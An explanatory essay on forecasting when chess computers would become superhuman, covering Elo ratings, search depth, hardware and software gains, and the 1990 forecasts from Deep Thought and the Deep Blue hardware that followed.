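# Forecasting the computing power needed for superhuman chess: how the answer depends on software progress

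## How a chess forecast turns playing strength into computing power and a date

In 1951 Alan Turing published a program, worked out on paper, for playing a full game of chess. A complete program was running on a computer by about 1957. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the forecasting group AI Impacts, puts that program at roughly the level of a human beginner, though on thin evidence. Over the next forty years, people in the field repeatedly tried to predict when a machine would beat the best human players. David Levy, an international master, bet in 1968 that no computer would defeat him in a match within ten years, and he won. Later forecasts were more quantitative because, as Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, designers had few chances to play their machines against strong humans, so they had to estimate in advance where a machine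 would fall on the human rating scale.

A forecast starts from a reference machine of known strength. The forecaster estimates how far the machine falls short of the best humans, converts that shortfall into a multiple of computing power, and then works out how long computers and programs will take to improve by that multiple. In a hypothetical working example, a machine needs ten times its present computing power to outplay every human, and the forecast has a horizon of ten years. The predicted date depends heavily on how much the forecaster expects better programs to help.

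### The Elo rating

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo designed so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If A's rating exceeds B's by D points, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal ratings give E = 0.5. For D = 200, the term 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games. The formula doesn't determine how many games are drawn, since 76 wins and 24 losses make 76 points, and so do 52 wins and 48 draws. Solving the formula for the rating difference gives D = 400 × log₁₀(E/(1−E)), so a player who scores 60 points in 100 games has performed about 70 rating points better than the opponent.

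A federation updates a player's rating by comparing the points the player scored over a set of games with the total expected, then changing the rating in proportion to the difference. On the scale of FIDE, the World Chess Federation, a master stands at about 2200 and a grandmaster at about 2500. Regan counts only 11 players who had ever reached 2800. Garry Kasparov was the first to do so and peaked at 2851, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014. To match the best humans, a machine therefore has to play at a level between 2850 and 2900.

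Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating applies only within the group of opponents that produced it. Stockfish's developers, whose free engine has been among the strongest for years, point out that each group needs an anchor, a player whose rating everyone accepts, and that ratings from groups with different anchors cannot be compared. The Computer Chess Index (2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3553 at its shortest time limit and 3665 at its longest, but neither can be compared directly with Carlsen's 2882. To place Stockfish on the human scale, a human would have to play it until they had a handful of wins and draws, which the developers think has become almost impossible.

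Draws also compress rating differences near the top of the scale. The Stockfish developers give the example of a match between two engines that ends with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly the better engine, yet its score of 58.5% corresponds to a lead of only 60 rating points. Regan argues that draws also put a ceiling on ratings. If an engine can draw half its games against any opponent, even a perfect one, that opponent scores at most 75% and can be rated at most 191 points higher. If the engine can draw nine games in ten, the maximum gap falls to 35 points. Rating points are therefore useful for a forecast only in the range where the players still beat each other fairly often, as humans and machines did in the 1980s and 1990s.

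### How an engine searches

An engine is a chess-playing program, as distinct from the computer it runs on. To choose a move, it searches ahead through its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those. One move by one side is a ply, and programmers measure the depth of a search in plies. Each position the engine examines is a node.

At the end of each line of play, the engine applies an evaluation function, a formula that gives the position a number. Regan describes the usual scheme, in which a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3 to 3.5, a rook about 5 and a queen 8.5 to 10, with corrections for factors such as mobility, pawn structure and king safety. The engine then works back to the present position. At each step it takes the highest value among the positions that can follow if it is the engine's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's. This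 procedure, called minimax, finds the move with the best outcome against the best defence, to the extent that the evaluation function is reliable.

The obstacle is the number of positions. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves. With 35 moves at every turn, there are 1,225 lines of two plies, about 1.5 million of four plies and more than two trillion of eight.

Alpha-beta pruning removes most of this work without changing the result. Suppose the engine has found that its first candidate move is worth 3 pawns against the best defence. It then tries a second move, and the first reply it examines holds the value down to 2. The second move is therefore worth at most 2, so the engine drops it without examining the opponent's other replies. How much work this saves depends on the order in which the engine tries the moves. With ideal ordering, a search to depth d examines about b^(d/2) nodes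 instead of about b^d, where b is the number of legal moves. Each further ply then multiplies the work by the square root of b, which is about 6 for chess. Programmers call this multiplier the effective branching factor.

Later programs got the branching factor below 6 by giving up the guarantee. With late move reductions, the engine searches the most promising moves to full depth and the rest to a shallower one. With null-move pruning, it gives the losing side two moves in a row and abandons the line if that side is still losing. Regan credits these two heuristics with much of the improvement due to software and puts the resulting branching factor below 2. Stockfish's developers give a figure of about 1.5 for version 15.1 at great depth. The engine discards more than 90% of the moves, so it misses some short checkmates that a plain minimax search would have found earlier.

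A computer that examines one million nodes per second can examine 180 million nodes in three minutes, the time it has for a move. The depth it reaches depends on the branching factor b, and doubling the processor's speed adds log 2 / log b to that depth.

| Effective branching factor | Depth reached with 180 million nodes | Extra depth when speed doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 35 (plain minimax) | 5.3 plies | 0.2 ply |
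| 6 (alpha-beta, good ordering) | 10.6 plies | 0.4 ply |
| 2 (with selective heuristics) | 27 plies | 1.0 ply |
| 1.5 (recent Stockfish) | 47 plies | 1.7 plies |

The computer is the same in every row. The depths do not measure strength on a common scale, because a ply in the bottom rows leaves out most of the positions that a ply in the top row includes. Nodes per second has a similar weakness for comparing engines, since one engine may do far more work on each node than another. Both numbers are useful for comparing one engine's performance on slower and faster machines.

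### Hardware gain and software gain

An engine's compute requirement is the computing power it needs to play at a given level. *Measuring hardware overhang*, an online essay from 2020, estimates that Stockfish 8 needs about 68 MIPS (millions of instructions per second, a rough measure of general-purpose computer speed) to play at Kasparov's rating of 2850. A worse engine would need more computing power to reach that rating, or might not reach it on any existing machine.

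Better hardware and better software both bring a level of play within reach. Over a given period, the hardware gain is the factor by which available computing power grows, and the software gain is the factor by which better programs reduce the computing power needed for a fixed level of play. The combined gain is the product of the two. If computers become four times as fast and programs come to need a quarter of the computing power, the effect is the same as running the old program on a computer sixteen times as fast.

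Rating lists tend to combine gains from hardware with gains from software. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has rated programs since the 1980s by playing them against each other, and in 2008 its top rating jumped by about four years' worth of progress at once. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes the jump partly to faster test computers and partly to Rybka 3, a strong new program added to the list at about the same time, but the list alone isn't enough to work out how much each contributed.

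Separating the contributions of hardware and software takes an experiment that holds one of them fixed. The obvious way is to give an old engine more time until it plays as well as a new one, then note how many times more it needed. Developers more often report the rating difference. Stockfish's team, for example, announced version 19 with a gain of up to 44 points over version 18, but a rating difference doesn't measure how much computing power the new version saves. For version 17, the team also reported the gain as a speedup: a user coming from version 14 could analyse games at least six times faster at about the same quality.

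The factor has to come from comparing versions at equal strength rather than equal depth. According to *Useful data*, a collection of measurements by the Stockfish project, version 10 examines about 338 times as many nodes as version 17 to reach a depth of 49 plies from the starting position. This ratio measures how much more selective the search has become. It is not a 338-fold software gain, because version 17 covers much less of the tree at that depth.

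*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* measures both the hardware gain and the software gain from 2013 to 2021. A good desktop processor from 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one from 2013. Stockfish 3, released in 2013, needed about 32 times the computing power to match Stockfish 13, which makes the software gain about 32-fold. Both figures come from a single engine and depend on the processors chosen for the test.

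### What counts as superhuman

A forecast also needs a definition of "superhuman". In chess, the word has meant either that a machine has beaten the best human in a match or that it has a higher rating than any human. AI Impacts has used both definitions. Its page on historic trends dates superhuman chess to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. Its page on the human performance range dates it to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached a rating of 2902 on the Swedish list, compared with Kasparov's 2851.

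A single match is weak evidence of playing strength. Deep Blue scored 58% of the points against Kasparov, which corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points, but Kasparov would have won by the same margin if one of Deep Blue's wins had been a loss. Under the expected-score formula, a machine rated 100 points below its opponent should score 36% of the points on average, yet it would still win a six-game match about 13% of the time if no game ended in a draw. Pooling matches would not solve the problem, because too few games were played. Regan estimates that the notable games between humans and computers under tournament conditions over forty years number in the low hundreds, with perhaps a dozen for any one version of a machine. The United States Chess Federation treats a rating based on 25 games or fewer as provisional.

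The rating criterion draws on many games, but they are between computers, and Regan notes that such games do not connect with the human rating system. The 2006 date therefore depends on how accurately the Swedish association aligned its list with human ratings. An error of 50 points in that alignment would erase Rybka's lead over Kasparov.

The choice between the two criteria can greatly change the estimate of computing power needed. If hardware doubles in speed every 18 months, it becomes 64 times faster over the nine years from 1997 to 2006. Two forecasters who agreed on everything about computers and programs could still differ by that much because they used different criteria. The match criterion also lets a forecast come true early through luck or because the human champion has a bad week.

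### From rating points to computing power

The bridge between ratings and computers is the Elo per doubling: the rating points an engine gains when its computing power or its thinking time doubles. Write it as e, and suppose for the moment that it stays constant. Closing a gap of D points then takes D/e doublings, and the compute gap, the factor by which computing power has to grow, is

G = 2^(D/e)

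For a machine rated 2650 and a target of 2850, D is 200.

| Elo per doubling | Doublings needed for 200 points | Compute gap G |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5.7 | 52x |
| 40 | 5.0 | 32x |
| 50 | 4.0 | 16x |
| 60 | 3.3 | 10x |
| 70 | 2.9 | 7x |
| 100 | 2.0 | 4x |

The tenfold requirement is therefore an estimate that depends on how many rating points each doubling of computing power adds. Closing a 200-point gap takes about 10 times the computing power at 60 points per doubling, but 32 times at 40. Because the relation is exponential, the requirement is also sensitive to the target. A machine rated level with a 2850 player would be expected to score only 50% against that player. To score 76%, it would have to play at 3050, which doubles the gap to 400 points and, at 60 points per doubling, raises the requirement from 10 times to about 100 times.

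Chess programmers have proposed values across the table's whole range for the Elo points gained per doubling of speed, mostly as rules of thumb in forum discussions. jack512, in *Computer Chess Strength*, cites a 1982 estimate of about 100 points by Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle. The most familiar figure is 50 to 70. Osterlund, in *Elo versus speed*, believes it comes from a 1991 book by David Levy and Monty Newborn, though he did not have the book to check. Byrne (2003), in *How many ELO-points can i expect for getting an Engine 20% faster*, quotes a formula by Ricardo Gibert that uses 50 points, which gives a 20% faster engine a gain of about 13. A figure at the low end, 35, comes from a discussion in the same week, *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, and is based on the Swedish list.

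Part of the spread comes from how people measured. In that discussion, Nerici (2003) recalled that Thompson had played a program against copies of itself, and thought large gains likely under those conditions. A faster copy finds everything the slower one finds and a little more. This advantage would be smaller against a differently built opponent, which is a reason to prefer figures below those from self-play when forecasting play against humans.

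Regan reports that in Thompson's experiments, Belle gained about 200 points for each additional ply at shallow depths. With a branching factor of 6, doubling the speed adds 0.39 ply, or about 77 points. According to a reply in the thread that jack512 began, a ply is worth only about 50 points in modern engines, but now often takes less than a doubling of time. Modern engines therefore gain more plies from each doubling but fewer points from each ply. These opposing changes are probably why a rule of thumb from the days of Belle's successors still gives the right order of magnitude for programs that search very differently.

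The forecast also depends on whether the extra computing power comes from longer thinking time or more processors. *Useful data* reports two tests in which Stockfish played a copy of itself in games of about a minute per side. With eight times the thinking time, it gained 218 points, or 73 per doubling. With eight processor threads instead of one, it gained 179, or 60 per doubling, because the threads duplicate some of each other's work. Closing a 200-point gap would take about 7 times the computing power at the first rate and about 10 times at the second. A forecaster who measured the gain from longer thinking time and then built a machine with more processors would therefore underestimate the computing power needed.

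The largest complication is that e falls as speed rises. In one such self-play test, *Doubling of time control*, the engine Komodo 9.3 gained 144 points from the first doubling of its thinking time and 51 from the eighth. A single value of e is therefore accurate at best near the speed where it was measured. It is safest to use for a gap of two or three doublings from a machine whose own e has been measured. With every further doubling the forecast becomes less reliable, and it generally underestimates the computing power required.

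### From computing power to a date

Let h be the factor by which available computing power grows in a year and s the factor by which better programs cut the compute requirement in a year. After t years the available power has grown by h^t and the requirement has shrunk by s^t. The machine reaches its target when the two together make up the compute gap, that is, when h^t × s^t = G. Taking logarithms gives

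t = log G / (log h + log s)

If hardware performance doubles every 18 months, a common statement of Moore's law, its yearly growth factor h is 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59, which compounds to roughly a hundredfold in ten years. If software improves tenfold per decade, its yearly factor s is about 1.26. If software improves as fast as hardware, s is also about 1.59.

| Assumption | h | s | Years for G = 10 | Years for G = 1,000 |
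|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware alone | 1.59 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 15 |
| Hardware, and software at 10x a decade | 1.59 | 1.26 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Software matches hardware | 1.59 | 1.59 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Software alone, at 10x a decade | 1.00 | 1.26 | 10 | 30 |

If superhuman chess requires ten times more computing power, software that improves as fast as hardware brings the date forward by two and a half years compared with no software progress. If it requires a thousand times more, the date comes forward by seven and a half years. This halves the wait in both cases, but the number of years saved grows with the logarithm of the required increase.

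The software assumption doesn't affect whether the machine will close a tenfold gap within ten years, because every row of the table shows it closing in that time. The assumption does matter for a thousandfold gap, which takes 15 years with hardware progress alone, almost exactly ten if software also improves 10x a decade, and seven and a half if software improves as fast as hardware. In ten years, hardware on this trend closes a gap of about 100x. Adding the 10x software gain raises that to about 1,000x, and software progress equal to hardware's raises it to about 10,000x.

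Closing a tenfold gap in ten years requires combined progress of only 26% a year from both sources. A forecaster who accepts the 18-month doubling and still gives ten years must expect another obstacle, such as a lack of money for the larger machine or a smaller rating gain than expected from the extra computing power.

The bottom row, where the computer never changes, describes a hardware overhang, the situation *Measuring hardware overhang* is named after. A hardware overhang exists when present computers would be fast enough for a task if someone knew how to write the program. The date then depends entirely on software progress.

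Because h and s enter the formula only through the sum of their logarithms, different histories can produce the same date. From 2013 to 2021, hardware improved by a factor of 8 and software by a factor of 32, for a combined gain of 256, or eight doublings in eight years. At one doubling a year, a tenfold gap closes in 3.3 years. The second row of the table gives the same result, but there hardware contributes two thirds of the progress, whereas from 2013 to 2021 software contributed five of the eight doublings. A correct date is therefore no evidence that the forecaster divided the progress correctly between hardware and software, but the division matters as soon as either one slows down.

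Uncertainty in the compute gap also makes the date uncertain. With hardware progress alone, closing a 200-point gap takes 7.5 years at 40 Elo points per doubling of compute and 4.3 years at 70. This difference of about three years is slightly larger than the effect of the software assumption at 60 points per doubling. When both assumptions vary, closing the same gap could take from 2.1 years (70 points per doubling, with software progress matching hardware) to 7.5 years (40 points, with no software progress). To judge a forecast that gives a single year, readers therefore need to know its assumed Elo per doubling as well as its software assumption.

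### The formula's assumptions

The formula is exact arithmetic, so any error in a forecast comes from the inputs. It assumes that hardware and software improve at steady rates. Their combined effect has been fairly steady. AI Impacts found that the top rating on the Swedish list rose close to a straight line from 1984 to 2018, with the jump of 2008 as the only notable departure. The separate rates have varied more. The eightfold hardware gain between 2013 and 2021 corresponds to a doubling every 32 months, much slower than the customary 18, at least for desktop processors in one price range. Software progress has also been uneven. On the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish gained 29 points at the shortest time limit between version 10 in late 2018 and version 11 in January 2020, and then 168 points by September 2020 with version 12, which introduced a neural network for evaluating positions.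 A forecaster who had estimated s from either interval would have been badly wrong about the other.

The formula also assumes that the best available programs run on the best available computers. It gives the date when the necessary program and computer exist. Before a match can take place, somebody still has to pay for the machine and adapt the program to it, and the human champion has to agree to play.

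The most doubtful assumption is that the software gain is one number, the same at every level of play and on every speed of hardware. The Stockfish project's own tests are evidence against it. In fast games, with ten seconds per side and a small increment for each move, version 14 needs about 6 times the thinking time to match version 17. In games with a minute per side, *Useful data* gives a factor of about 16. This second figure is less certain because it is extrapolated. The published results for those games stop at an eightfold time handicap, at which the newer engine still came out ahead. But even the lower bound of 8 is more than 6, so the improvement between these two versions is worth more when the engines have more computing power.

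Version 17 appeared a little over three years after version 14, so a factor of 6 amounts to a software gain of 1.76 times a year, and a factor of 16 to 2.39 times. If hardware doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold gap closes in 6.7 years at the lower rate and 5.2 at the higher, so the forecast date depends on which pair of games is used to calculate the rate. The problem is worse for a forecast made on an old, slow machine, because the programs that matter ten years later will be written for the computers of that time. Their advantage over older programs may be considerable on those computers but much smaller on the forecaster's machine. A software gain measured on today's hardware therefore cannot simply be projected back to the computers of 1990, nor can one measured on 1990 hardware simply be projected forward.

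## The forecasts made from Deep Thought in 1990

The earliest chess forecasts were not based on measurements of how much Elo programs gained per doubling of computing power. In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the first researchers in artificial intelligence, predicted that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes his reasons: one computer played a fair game of checkers, another composed music, several could play rudimentary chess, and research was moving quickly. He did not estimate how far those programs were from a champion. The forecast was thirty years too early, but in an email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in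 futurology" and said he would make them again.

David Levy's bet of 1968 was based on just as little measurement. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls beating John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, in a game at a party. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy, who had easily beaten a program a few weeks before, bet £500 when he was earning £895 a year. Seymour Papert, who joined the bet later, thought five years would be enough. In 1978 Levy beat the program Chess 4.7 by 3½ to 1½. McCarthy's forecast had been about better ideas, but the machines had improved mainly by looking at more positions. He paid up and wrote that he had expected Levy to lose to an intelligent program, and was sorry that the real progress had come from brute-force search.

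Levy's run ended in December 1989, when Deep Thought beat him 4–0. Graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University had built the machine around a chess chip they had designed. By then forecasters also had a measured relation between search and strength, which Simon and McCarthy had lacked.

### Belle against itself

Ken Thompson had obtained that relation in the early 1980s by having two copies of his machine Belle play each other. The copies were identical except that one searched one ply deeper, so any difference in results came from depth. If the deeper copy scores 16 points out of 20, for example, the extra ply is worth 241 rating points.

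*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the results. In 1982 Thompson played five matches of 20 games, at depths from three to eight plies, and found an average gain of 246 points per ply. A year later he and Joe Condon played every version from four to nine plies against every other, also in matches of 20 games, and found an average gain of 217. Each ply multiplied the work by about six, or 2.6 doublings, so these gains correspond to 95 and 84 points per doubling.

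To extend the relation to much faster machines, a forecaster has to know whether the gain per ply shrinks with depth. Twenty games per match are far too few to find out. A score of 15 out of 20 corresponds to a lead of 191 points, but Heinz's formula for the sampling error gives a 95% range from about 40 to almost 480. The average over a whole experiment is more precise, but it cannot be used to tell whether the later plies were worth less than the earlier ones. The 1983 results hinted at a decline from six plies onwards. Heinz judged that no self-play result published before his own, including this one, was statistically significant, and that a reliable test would take at least 1,000 games per match. Ten years after the forecasts from Deep Thought, his own experiment, with 17,150 games played by the commercial program Fritz 6, did find diminishing returns.

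Measurements of this quality were consistent with almost any forecast of when chess computers would become superhuman. A history of computer chess in the collection that Thompson (1990) prefaced describes a panel discussion at a computing conference in 1984. Monty Newborn expected an unbeatable chess computer in five years, Tony Scherzer and Robert Hyatt expected one around the end of the century, and Tony Marsland said never, or not until someone knew the limits of human skill. Thompson, who had already published his Belle results, would say only that it was inevitable eventually.

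### A rating near 3000

Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, a short section of the book *Parallel Computing Works*, sets out a forecast from the standpoint of 1990. It concerns the strongest machine that someone could build within five years "using today's techniques". The reference machine is Deep Thought, at 500,000 positions per second. Better chip designs and manufacturing would make each processor about 30 times as fast, on the assumption that speed doubles every year for five years. A machine with 1,000 such processors would gain a further factor of 250, because the processors would lose about three quarters of their capacity to duplicated work and waiting. The product is

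500,000 × 30 × 250 = 3.75 billion positions per second

This is 7,500 times Deep Thought's speed, or 12.9 doublings. Robinson assumes that each doubling adds 40 points for ratings above 2500, a figure he calls a naive extrapolation of Thompson's results. Belle gained more than twice as much per doubling in self-play, so the forecast assumes a decline in the gain per doubling that nobody had yet demonstrated. At 40 points each, the 12.9 doublings add about 515 points, which would raise the new machine's rating from near 2500 to near 3000.

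Most of the predicted gain comes from the thousand processors, which supply 8 of the 12.9 doublings. Faster chips supply the other 4.9. If chips kept doubling in speed every year, a machine with as many processors as Deep Thought would need almost 13 years to become 7,500 times as fast. The five-year date therefore assumes that somebody will pay for a much larger computer and that the program will run well on it. Robinson acknowledged that communication between processors would have to become dramatically faster than on the nCUBE-1, the parallel computer used for the book's own results, and that how far it could improve was poorly understood. He also thought that the deep positional play of the best humans might defeat such an unbalanced machine, and he recalled the computer scientists who had lost their bets to Levy.

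Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million positions per second. That is 400 times Deep Thought's 500,000, or 8.6 doublings. At 40 rating points per doubling, Deep Blue would have a rating of about 2850, almost exactly Kasparov's peak.

The close agreement is partly luck. Deep Thought's official rating was on the United States Chess Federation (USCF) scale, which Levy estimated ran about 150 points higher than the international one. *Aegon Tournament 1990; Hitech best overall* (Berliner, 1990) used a difference of about 100. If the 2500 in the calculation is an American rating, the calculation puts Deep Blue between 2700 and 2750 on the international scale, on which Kasparov was rated 2851. Deep Blue's actual strength is also uncertain. Allowing for the difference in scales and an error of 100 points either way in Deep Blue's strength, any value from about 30 to about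 70 points per doubling would fit the outcome. Any improvement in the program between 1990 and 1997 would lower these values further, because the calculation attributes the whole gain to speed. The outcome is reasonable evidence that a doubling was worth less at this level than the 84 to 95 points measured on Belle, but it is too imprecise to establish a value of 40.

The hardware forecast was well off. Deep Blue came two years after the five-year horizon and reached about one nineteenth of the predicted speed. But at 40 points per doubling, a nineteenfold shortfall lowers the rating by only about 170 points, and Robinson's machine had a margin of about 150 points over Kasparov. In general, large errors in computing power cause much smaller errors in a rating forecast, because the rating rises with the logarithm of computing power.

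### A rating of 3400

The builders of Deep Thought, three of whom had by then joined IBM, made a bolder prediction in *Scientific American* in October 1990. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) gave the machine's speed as 750,000 positions per second. Deep Thought had scored 50% in ten tournament games against grandmasters and 86% in 14 games against international masters. Its USCF rating was 2552, and it had performed above 2600 since reaching that speed.

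The team planned for the next machine to search about a billion positions per second. Feng-hsiung Hsu was designing a chip more than three times as fast as the whole of Deep Thought, and running 1,000 of these chips together was expected to multiply the speed by at least another 300. The team wrote that if the observed relation between speed and strength held, the new machine would have a rating of 3400, about 800 points above Deep Thought and 500 above Kasparov's record.

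The figure of 3400 follows from two numbers in the same article: each extra ply adds 200 rating points and multiplies the work by six. Going from 750,000 positions per second to a billion is a 1,333-fold increase, which is about six to the fourth power (1,296). The extra speed therefore allows a search four plies deeper, which adds 800 points. That is 77 points per doubling of speed, with no allowance for diminishing returns.

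Robinson and the Deep Thought team considered similar machines, but their forecast ratings differ by 400 points because they assumed different gains per doubling. This disagreement matters even more for the compute requirement. On the scale where Deep Thought was rated 2600, Kasparov's record was 2900, 300 points higher.

| Elo per doubling | Rating at a billion positions per second | Speedup needed to close 300 points | Speed needed, in positions per second |
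|---|---|---|---|
| 77 (Hsu and colleagues) | 3400 | 15x | 11 million |
| 40 (Robinson) | about 3015 | 180x | 136 million |

A forecaster in 1990 could thus have used the designers' own relation to defend a requirement close to the working example's tenfold figure. Deep Blue ended up 267 times as fast as the Deep Thought described in the article. One narrow match win doesn't prove that it needed all that speed, but if a fifteenfold speedup had been enough to equal Kasparov, Deep Blue should have won far more easily.

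The first published doubts concerned the forecast rating of 3400. Alliot (1990), in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, translated a commentary by Pierre Nolot from the French edition of the magazine. Nolot pointed out that a machine rated 3400 would take about 24 points from a 25-game match against Kasparov, who then had an international rating of 2800, and asked why the team wrote only of threatening the champion. Hsu answered in the same online discussion that 3400 came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the English text made the team's reservations fairly obvious. The reservations do appear in that text, where Hsu and colleagues believed that speed alone would let the machine mount a serious challenge but counted on a long list of other improvements for it to win, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

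Kasparov objected that ratings leave out preparation. He accepted that a machine searching a billion positions per second might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!", because the best players could prepare to exploit its particular weaknesses. Levy's experience gives this some support. In 1978 he won by making quiet moves whose purpose the program could not search deeply enough to see, and he lost the one game in which he tried sharp tactical play instead. But he prepared similarly for Deep Thought in 1989 and lost every game. Anti-computer play seems to have helped a lot against a program some 200 points weaker, but it was not enough against a machine that was clearly stronger than the player. Kasparov's own forecasting record was also poor. In January 1988 he ruled out a computer beating a grandmaster before 2000, and Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

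Alliot asked whether messages between processors would slow the system down as their number grew to 1,000. The team had already had trouble with six. An experimental six-processor Deep Thought, searching more than two million positions per second, lost both games of an exhibition match to Kasparov in October 1989, and Hsu and colleagues found its play disappointing. Defects in the four- and six-processor versions then forced the team to use only two processors for a game against Anatoly Karpov the following February. To meet the predicted date of 1992, the team had about two years to solve this problem with more than a hundred times as many processors.

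### Hitech's gain on unchanged hardware

Hans Berliner, whose group at Carnegie Mellon ran a rival machine called Hitech, thought the emphasis on speed was mistaken. In May 1990 he announced that Hitech had tied for the best score in a Dutch tournament of 14 computers and 14 strong humans, and had beaten David Bronstein, a former challenger for the world title. Hitech's American rating had risen from 2150 in 1985, when it began to play, to 2413, and Berliner said the hardware had not become any faster. He credited the rise to chess knowledge, mainly patterns for recognising important kinds of position.

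This is a rare case of a software gain measured against human opponents on the same computer. The gain was 263 points in five years. A rival program with unchanged software would have needed about 10 times the computing power to improve as much if each extra ply added 200 points, or about 95 times if each doubling of computing power added 40 points.

Hsu replied within hours that Hitech's rating of 2413 was about what one would expect from its speed alone, and that Deep Thought slowed to the same speed might also be rated only about 2400. His arithmetic is correct. Hitech searched 120,000 positions per second, a little less than a sixth of Deep Thought's 750,000. Slowing Deep Thought to that speed would reduce its search by one ply, or 200 points, and lower its rating from 2600 to 2400.

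The reply is consistent with Berliner's measurement but suggests a different interpretation of it. If other programs reached 2400 at that speed, then Hitech in 1985 was playing about 250 points below what its hardware allowed, and much of its later rise came from a new program catching up with the others. That gain is still software progress, because the same computer played better. But it is a poor basis for predicting the next five years, since a program can catch up only once. The starting figure of 2150 is also uncertain, because a machine that has just begun to play has few rated games.

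Hsu then made a larger concession to software than Berliner had asked for. He estimated that the best commercial programs, which ran on ordinary microprocessors, were about 300 points stronger than the top academic machines would have been at the same speed. That difference is equivalent to searching one and a half plies deeper, which takes about 15 times the computing power. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* also concedes that the top commercial machines' evaluation functions, developed over many years, were probably better than Deep Thought's. Hsu wrote that the progress of the commercial programs left him "scared stiff". He still believed that speed alone would be enough to beat the champion, but he didn't think it should be the only emphasis.

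Taken at face value, the estimate implies a hardware overhang. Deep Thought played at about 2600, and 300 more points would have brought it level with Kasparov's 2900 without a faster chip. The mathematician Noam Elkies noticed this implication in the same discussion but doubted it. He supposed that the commercial programs' advantage would be well below 300 points at the academic machines' speeds, since otherwise they would be playing at around 3000. A self-play experiment by Berliner's group points the same way. Heinz reports that Hitech gained 195 points per ply, while Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge, gained 232. With only 16 games per match, the difference could easily be chance, but if it is real, deeper search made up for some of the missing knowledge, and knowledge would be worth less on a faster machine. The overhang would also have been hard to exploit in practice, because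 Deep Thought computed much of its evaluation in special circuits, and nobody could simply load a commercial program onto them.

### What the forecasts assumed about software

By writing "using today's techniques", Robinson explicitly assumed a software gain of 1, with all progress coming from hardware. Hsu and colleagues appear to have made the same assumption for their figure of 3400, because they calculated it from speed alone. When they predicted victory, they also relied on better software, but they gave no number for the improvement.

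The predicted rating of 3400 may still include some unnoticed software progress. The team traced the rule of 200 points per ply to the 1970s, when programmers saw ratings rise almost in line with search depth. But those ratings came from successive programs, and programmers improved the code as they moved to faster computers. Levy, who helped run the decade's computer tournaments, thought the steady progress came mainly from what programmers learned from each other there. The rule therefore attributes some of the gains from better software to search depth, and would overestimate the improvement of a machine that only became faster. Thompson's self-play matches avoid this problem because both copies ran the same program, though the matches may exaggerate the gain from deeper search against other opponents.

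The software assumption's effect on the date is easiest to see in rating points per year. The table gives the time needed to close the 300-point gap between Deep Thought and Kasparov, assuming that hardware doubles in speed every 18 months, as in the standard trend, and that software adds Hitech's 53 points a year.

| Elo per doubling | Points per year from hardware | Years with hardware alone | Years with software at Hitech's rate |
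|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 52 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 27 | 11.2 | 3.8 |

Counting from October 1990, the forecast dates range from 1993 to the beginning of 2002. The software assumption changes the date by three years at 77 points per doubling and by more than seven years at 40, because software accounts for a larger share of the progress when hardware gains are slower. Deep Blue won after six and a half years, which falls between the extremes and is compatible with several combinations, such as 77 points per doubling with very little software progress, or 40 points per doubling with about 19 points a year from software.

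Hardware actually improved faster than the standard trend assumed in both combinations, because IBM paid for a large special-purpose machine. Speed rose 267-fold, doubling about every ten months. At 40 points per doubling, that speedup is worth 322 points, enough to close the 300-point gap without better software. At 30 points per doubling, it is worth 242, and better software has to add the remaining 58.

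## How much computing power Deep Blue used

Positions searched per second are enough to compare Deep Blue with Deep Thought, because Feng-hsiung Hsu designed the chips for both. But an ordinary computer needs thousands of instructions to do what a chess chip did in about ten steps. To estimate how fast a general-purpose computer must be to play like Deep Blue, a forecaster has to convert positions into instructions, and published conversions for the same machine differ by a factor of about 20.

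### The machine of May 1997

Hsu (1999) describes Deep Blue as having 30 IBM RS/6000 processors joined by a fast switching network. Each processor controlled 16 chess chips, 480 in all, and each chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, for a maximum of about one billion positions per second. In practice the machine sustained about 200 million per second, or 36 billion in a normal three-minute move. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report 512 chips, and IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page of company history, counts 32 processors. Both counts are about 7% higher than Hsu's, a difference too small to matter for a forecast.

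In a 12-ply search, one processor searched the first four plies in software and reached about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched four plies deeper from these positions, reaching about a million, and the chips searched the last four plies. The software therefore controlled two thirds of the search depth, although it handled less than 1% of the positions.

Each chip was a complete chess machine with its own move generator, an eight-by-eight array of circuits with one cell per square. To find a capture, the chip sent signals from the pieces of the side to move, along the lines they could move on, and picked out the most valuable enemy piece that a signal reached. It then sent signals back from that square to find the least valuable piece able to take it. The chip therefore tried a pawn taking a queen before a queen taking a pawn, the kind of ordering alpha-beta pruning needs.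 The circuits considered all the moves at once, which took no extra time, while a program on an ordinary processor has to work through them in sequence.

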